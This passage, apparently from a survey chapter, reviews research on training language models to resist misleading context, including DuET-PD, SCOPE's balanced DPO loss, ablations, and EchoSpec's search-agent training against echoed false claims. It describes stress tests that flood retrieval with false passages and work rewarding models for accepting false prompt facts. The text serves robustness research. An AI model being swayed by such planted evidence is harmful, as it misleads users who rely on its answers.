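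Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested a similar method on longer exchanges. In their test, DuET-PD, the model answers a multiple-choice question and then faces three turns of argument. The arguments support a wrong option if the model's first answer was right, and the right option if it was wrong. Their training method, Holistic DPO, uses "baseline" examples that reward a right first answer, "resist" examples that reward refuting a misleading argument, and "relent" examples that reward accepting a valid one.

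The results for Llama-3.1-8B depended heavily on the subject. "Overturned" is the share of initially correct answers that the arguments changed to wrong ones, and "corrected" is the share of initially wrong answers that they changed to correct ones.

| Training | Knowledge, overturned | Knowledge, corrected | Safety, overturned | Safety, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
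| Resist examples without relent | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Holistic DPO | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Holistic DPO brought the model close to selective trust on safety questions. The model's accuracy after three misleading arguments rose from 4.21% to 76.54%, and it still accepted about as many corrections as before. Part of that gain came from first-answer accuracy, which rose from 72.0% to 89.0%. On knowledge questions, accuracy after misleading arguments rose only from 1.25% to 9.93%.

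A likely reason is that the model could answer only 37% of the knowledge questions by itself, so it had little basis for judging the arguments. Safe and unsafe options are easier to tell apart by their content. But the two question sets also differ in other ways, and Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### How SCOPE builds its training examples

Selective Context Preference Optimization (SCOPE), which Sun and colleagues published in 2026, applies the same idea to text that accompanies a question. It uses the four conditions of the MIST benchmark and has six steps:

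1. Take 5,000 questions that are not in MIST, and write each one in all four conditions.
2. Run the untrained model and look for questions that it answers correctly without context and wrongly with misleading context.
3. Pair the correct response with the wrong one. Both are complete responses, including the reasoning.
4. Discard pairs in which a response is incomplete, badly formed or refers to hidden help.
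5. Put the same pair after each of the four versions of the question, which makes four training examples.
6. Train the model with DPO, giving each condition a quarter of the examples.

In the fuel-cost question, for instance, a model might answer $48 without context and $24 when "the official answer key" lists 24. SCOPE trains the model to prefer the $48 response whether the key is absent, lists 24, lists 48 or has a blank entry.

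When the run without context gave no usable correct response to a question, Sun and colleagues gave the model a private diagnostic note and kept the new response if it was correct and did not mention the note. This method produced 82 of Qwen3-4B's 1,393 pairs and 887 of Llama-3.2-3B's 2,360. The simple description in step 2 therefore does not cover a substantial part of Llama's training data.

### The DPO loss

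A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. For one example, the DPO loss depends on how far training has changed the probabilities of the two responses:

s(z, r) = β · log [π_θ(r | z) / π_ref(r | z)]

Δ = s(z, r⁺) − s(z, r⁻)

loss = −log σ(Δ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is the prompt, including any added context;
- r is a response, with r⁺ for the preferred one and r⁻ for the rejected one;
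- π_θ(r | z) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response r after prompt z, and θ stands for its parameters;
- π_ref(r | z) is the same probability in a frozen copy of the original model;
- β sets how strongly a change in the probabilities affects the loss, and is 0.1 here;
- σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), which turns Δ into a number between 0 and 1.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both scores and Δ are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred response ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. Then Δ is 0.1 · (log 10 + log 10), or about 0.46, and the loss falls to about 0.49. (All logarithms are natural.)

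SCOPE leaves this formula alone and averages it over the four conditions:

L = 0.25 · L_misleading + 0.25 · L_none + 0.25 · L_correct + 0.25 · L_irrelevant,

where each term is the average loss for the examples in that condition.

Balancing the training examples is meant to keep the model from learning to contradict every hint, which would lower its loss if all the hints were false. In the correct-context examples the hint is right, so contradicting it raises the loss. The other two conditions should keep the model from getting worse at questions without hints.

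### Results and baselines

The table shows how SCOPE and three other training methods performed on MIST, in per cent. The supervised fine-tuning baseline used SCOPE's prompts and preferred responses but not the rejected ones. Self-distillation trained the model on its own current responses with diagnostic feedback.

| Model and training | No context | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
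| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 17.4 |
| DPO, misleading only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |
| Self-distillation | 93.2 | 80.3 | 95.9 | 91.2 | 20.1 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
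| DPO, misleading only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 23.3 |
| Self-distillation | 63.0 | 51.7 | 73.7 | 63.7 | 34.1 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 20.6 |

SCOPE cut SC2W by about half on Qwen and a third on Llama. It was also the only method that did not lower either model's accuracy in any of the other conditions.

DPO on misleading cases alone raised Llama's accuracy with misleading context by 8.9 points, slightly more than SCOPE did, but lowered its accuracy with correct context by 22.1 points. By the break-even rule, it helps only when more than 22.1/31.0, or about 71%, of contexts are misleading, and few systems would face that high a share. Supervised fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy with misleading context by 7.3 points and lowered it with correct context by 5.0, for a threshold of about 41%.

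With misleading context, Qwen's accuracy was nearly the same whichever method was used. The four training methods reached 80.3% to 81.0%, and the plain warning reached 80.2%. SCOPE outperformed the warning mainly in the other conditions, by 2.2 points without context and 1.6 points with correct context. On Llama, those differences were 3.0 and 2.8 points. Most training runs took about three hours on eight data-centre GPUs, not counting the work of building the examples. Sun and colleagues did not test SCOPE and the warning together.

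Each method also had only one training seed, so another run might change the smaller differences.

Many errors remained after training. SCOPE repaired 188 of the 331 answers that misleading context had turned wrong in Qwen. In one that it didn't repair, a sum about splitting a restaurant bill, the model still followed a plausible search snippet. When the false evidence came from a retrieved document, as it could in a RAG system, the share of correct answers it overturned (SC2W) fell from 52.0% to 24.7% on Qwen and from 45.1% to 29.9% on Llama.

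Sun and colleagues tested frontier models on MIST but trained only these two small ones. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' results with a 70B Llama give some reason to think that balanced training also works on larger models. The Llama's training data came from conversations between models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so a large model does not have to generate its own examples.

### Ablations and transfer tests

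An ablation removes one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on several reduced versions of the SCOPE data.

| Training pairs | No context | Misleading | Correct | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 16.3 |
| Without correct context | 93.1 | 79.7 | 96.6 | 15.7 |
| Without irrelevant context | 93.8 | 79.6 | 96.9 | 16.6 |
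| Without the no-context condition | 93.4 | 79.1 | 97.1 | 17.0 |
| Unmatched or random pairs | 92.4 | 72.7 | 97.7 | 23.6 |

Accuracy with misleading context was 8.0 points lower when the pairs did not match, but only 1 or 2 points lower when any one of the other conditions was removed.

Leaving out the correct-context pairs lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1.5 points with correct context and by 1.9 with no context. Correct context therefore still improved the model's score by at least as much as before, so the omission did not make Qwen distrust correct context in particular. For Qwen, these pairs seem to protect general accuracy more than they teach the model to use good evidence. Llama would have been the more informative model for this ablation, because training it on misleading cases alone did so much damage.

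Sun and colleagues also tested the trained models on 300 questions from each of three outside tests. GSM-IC adds an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, GSM-Plus alters the problems themselves, and a sycophancy test measures whether the model repeats a user's mistaken belief. The table gives percentages, and higher is better except in the last column.

| Model and training | GSM-IC | GSM-Plus | Sycophancy test, accuracy | Followed the user's belief |
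|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 98.3 | 84.0 | 57.0 | 18.0 |
| DPO, misleading only | 99.0 | 85.3 | 57.3 | 16.0 |
| SCOPE | 99.7 | 87.3 | 60.3 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 80.7 | 64.0 | 53.0 | 14.3 |
| DPO, misleading only | 90.0 | 63.3 | 51.0 | 13.0 |
| SCOPE | 90.7 | 66.0 | 53.3 | 14.0 |

The only large gain is Llama's 10 points on GSM-IC, and DPO on misleading cases alone gained nearly as much. With 300 questions, most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance. SCOPE did not make either model noticeably less likely to follow the user. None of the three tests requires a model to choose between a true and a false document, so they are better evidence that the training did no harm elsewhere than that selective trust carries over.

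### Judging the evidence or solving the question alone

A weakness of SCOPE's balanced design is that it penalizes a model for contradicting good hints but not for ignoring them. The preferred response is the same in all four conditions and is correct regardless of the added text, so a model that ignored the text and solved every training question by itself would satisfy all four parts of the loss.

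The source of the preferred responses adds to the problem. For Qwen, 1,311 of the 1,393 preferred responses came from runs without context, so they cannot refer to the text in the training prompt. When the answer key is right, the model learns to prefer a response that reaches $48 without using the key.

The correct-context pairs may also be too easy. The rejected response often refers to the misleading hint. In one, for example, Qwen wrote that its wrong sum "aligns with the reference answer". That response makes little sense after a prompt whose reference gives a different sum, so the untrained model probably already assigned it a low probability.

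Unlike SCOPE, the earlier persuasion methods include some examples that start from a wrong answer and reward the model for accepting a correction. A model that always relied on itself would miss the reward on these examples.

After SCOPE, both models still used correct context nearly as much as they did before training. Llama scored 80.0% with correct context and about 72% with none, a benefit of 8.0 points, compared with 9.0 before training. Qwen's benefit was 3.1 points, compared with 3.6 before. By contrast, after DPO on misleading cases alone, Llama scored 14.5 points lower with correct context than with none. It was rejecting right answers because a hint supported them, rather than just ignoring the hints.

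However, these scores do not show that the models judge the evidence. Correct context can raise the score only on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. On those questions, a model that accepted every hint would gain just as much from the correct ones. SC2W would not detect this behavior, because it covers only questions that the model gets right on its own. A model could therefore do well on MIST by keeping its own answer whenever it has one and accepting any text whenever it does not.

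Researchers could directly test whether the trained model distinguishes correct text from misleading text by taking the questions it misses without context and counting how often it adopts the answer from each kind of text. It would not be distinguishing between them if both rates were 60%, but if it adopted 60% of the correct answers and only 20% of the misleading ones, it would have some way of telling them apart without first solving the question.

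The training method does not extend to evidence that the model cannot check, such as a report that a company's board approved a merger last week. SCOPE uses questions that the model answers correctly without context, and the model cannot answer a question about the merger that way. A diagnostic note could produce a correct response, but the training would then reward the model for stating a fact that its prompt does not support. The reported results therefore apply to checkable questions, and there is little reason to expect the same gains on others.

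### Making the right answer depend on the evidence

One way around this limit is to change the evidence so that the right answer changes too. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) does this for search agents, which are models that write their own search queries and decide when to stop and answer. It focuses on echoes, which are paraphrased copies of a single unsupported claim that can fill the search results and hide the one page that settles the question.

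They first measured how vulnerable search agents were to false claims. Their agents searched 21 million Wikipedia passages up to four times per question and saw three passages per search. Eight passages repeating a false claim overturned 58% to 73% of an agent's previously correct answers, even though the original passage was still in the collection. A model with 32 billion parameters was about as vulnerable as one with 7 billion.

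Ordinary reinforcement learning made the problem worse. Search-R1, an agent that other researchers trained to match the right answer exactly, followed the echoes 4 to 5 points more often than the model it started from. Such training also rewards guessing, because a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero. After Yang and colleagues trained a 7B model this way, it abstained on between 3% and 14% of questions when they deleted the evidence, down from 47% before training.

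The agents' main failure was stopping their search too soon. With eight echoes present, agents followed the false claim in 25% to 34% of cases when they found the original passage and in 70% to 85% when they did not. Some of this gap may arise because the passage is easier to find for easier questions.

EchoSpec trains an agent on altered versions of the document collection, each with a known target answer.

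| Change to the collection | Target answer |
|---|---|
| Extra copies of the original passage | Unchanged |
| Echoes of a false claim | Unchanged |
| Echoes of the true claim | Unchanged |
| The original passage now gives a different answer | The different answer |
| No passage gives the answer | Abstain |

An agent that relies only on stored knowledge fails in the last two rows, and SCOPE does not penalize this reliance. True and false echoes have the same wording except for the answer, so the agent cannot recognize the false ones by their style or number.

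The training has two stages. In the first, a 32B model receives a hint about which articles lead to the answer and produces examples of successful searches. The researchers remove the hint and fine-tune the smaller agent on these examples. In the second stage, the agent makes several attempts at each question and receives a reward for each:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, with the original passage found | 1 |
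| Abstains when the evidence is missing | 1 |
| Right answer without finding the original passage | α, between 0 and 1 |
| Abstains although the evidence exists | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −λ |

The penalty λ determines how sure the agent should be before it answers. Suppose it has found the original passage and its answer has probability p of being right. Answering then earns p − (1 − p) · λ on average, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is better when

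p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with λ = 4 it is 80%.

Standard GRPO would defeat this design because it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts abstain, with a reward of 0, and six give wrong answers, with a reward of −λ. The average is −0.75λ and the standard deviation is about 0.43λ, so the abstentions end up at +1.73 and the wrong answers at −0.58 for every value of λ. A mild penalty then pushes the agent towards abstaining as strongly as a severe one. With λ = 0.1, standard GRPO led the agent to abstain on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. EchoSpec therefore leaves out the division. It also adds a bonus for finding the original passage, regardless of the final answer.

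After training, agents based on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters followed the claim in 29% to 31% of cases with eight echoes. The rate for the Qwen2.5-7B agent was 30 to 44 percentage points lower than the rates for seven agents that other groups had released. But the trained agents still found the original passage in only 26% to 27% of cases, so part of the improvement probably comes from abstaining or answering from other evidence.

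EchoSpec does not solve the problem of convincing forgeries. In its training data, the original passage is always right by definition, and the echoes are short claims with no supporting evidence. The data in the fourth row of the collection table even trains the agent to believe an edited original. The agent can learn to prefer a documented source to repeated assertions, which is useful on the open web. But a forged report with invented data, like those Wan and colleagues wrote, looks like an original source, so the agent would probably prefer it too.

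### Deciding in advance what to trust

Researchers also train models to do the opposite and believe what they read. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses GRPO to reward a model for acting as if a false fact in its prompt were true, without mentioning where the fact came from. The model became steadily more accepting of new false facts as the number of different facts in training grew. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares GRPO, supervised fine-tuning and DPO as ways to make models follow the context. One of its training mixes is 78% conflicts and 22% ordinary questions. The same algorithms can produce a more sceptical or a more trusting model, depending on what the developer rewards.

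Researchers sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. In a robustness experiment, *SOAR* (2026) replaces correct evidence with misleading information while search agents are learning, and treats falling back on stored knowledge as a failure. Its own agent's average score fell by 0.019, compared with 0.038 for two earlier agents. But agents could answer the questions in this experiment from stored knowledge, so the behaviour *SOAR* discourages is close to what SCOPE rewards. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) fine-tunes a model to use reliable documents and to fall back on stored knowledge when the documents are unreliable, and reports better resistance to misleading ones. Its loss also penalises empty answers and answers that end too early.

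When true and false documents look alike and the model cannot check them, it can learn little more from training than how often the training documents were right. Suppose an agent trains under EchoSpec's reward with λ = 1, and 60% of such documents are false. Answers based on a document are then right 40% of the time, which is below the 50% threshold for answering, so the agent should learn to abstain. In a company archive where 95% of the documents are right, the same agent would decline to use nearly all of them.

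This kind of training fixes the level of trust in advance, whereas Pham Van and Tran's system takes the share of documents that are correct as a setting. A developer could try to combine the two approaches by varying that share during training and stating it in the prompt. Many models ignore stated reliability, so the model would need to learn to use the figure. Pan and colleagues' work with source labels suggests that fine-tuning can teach this.
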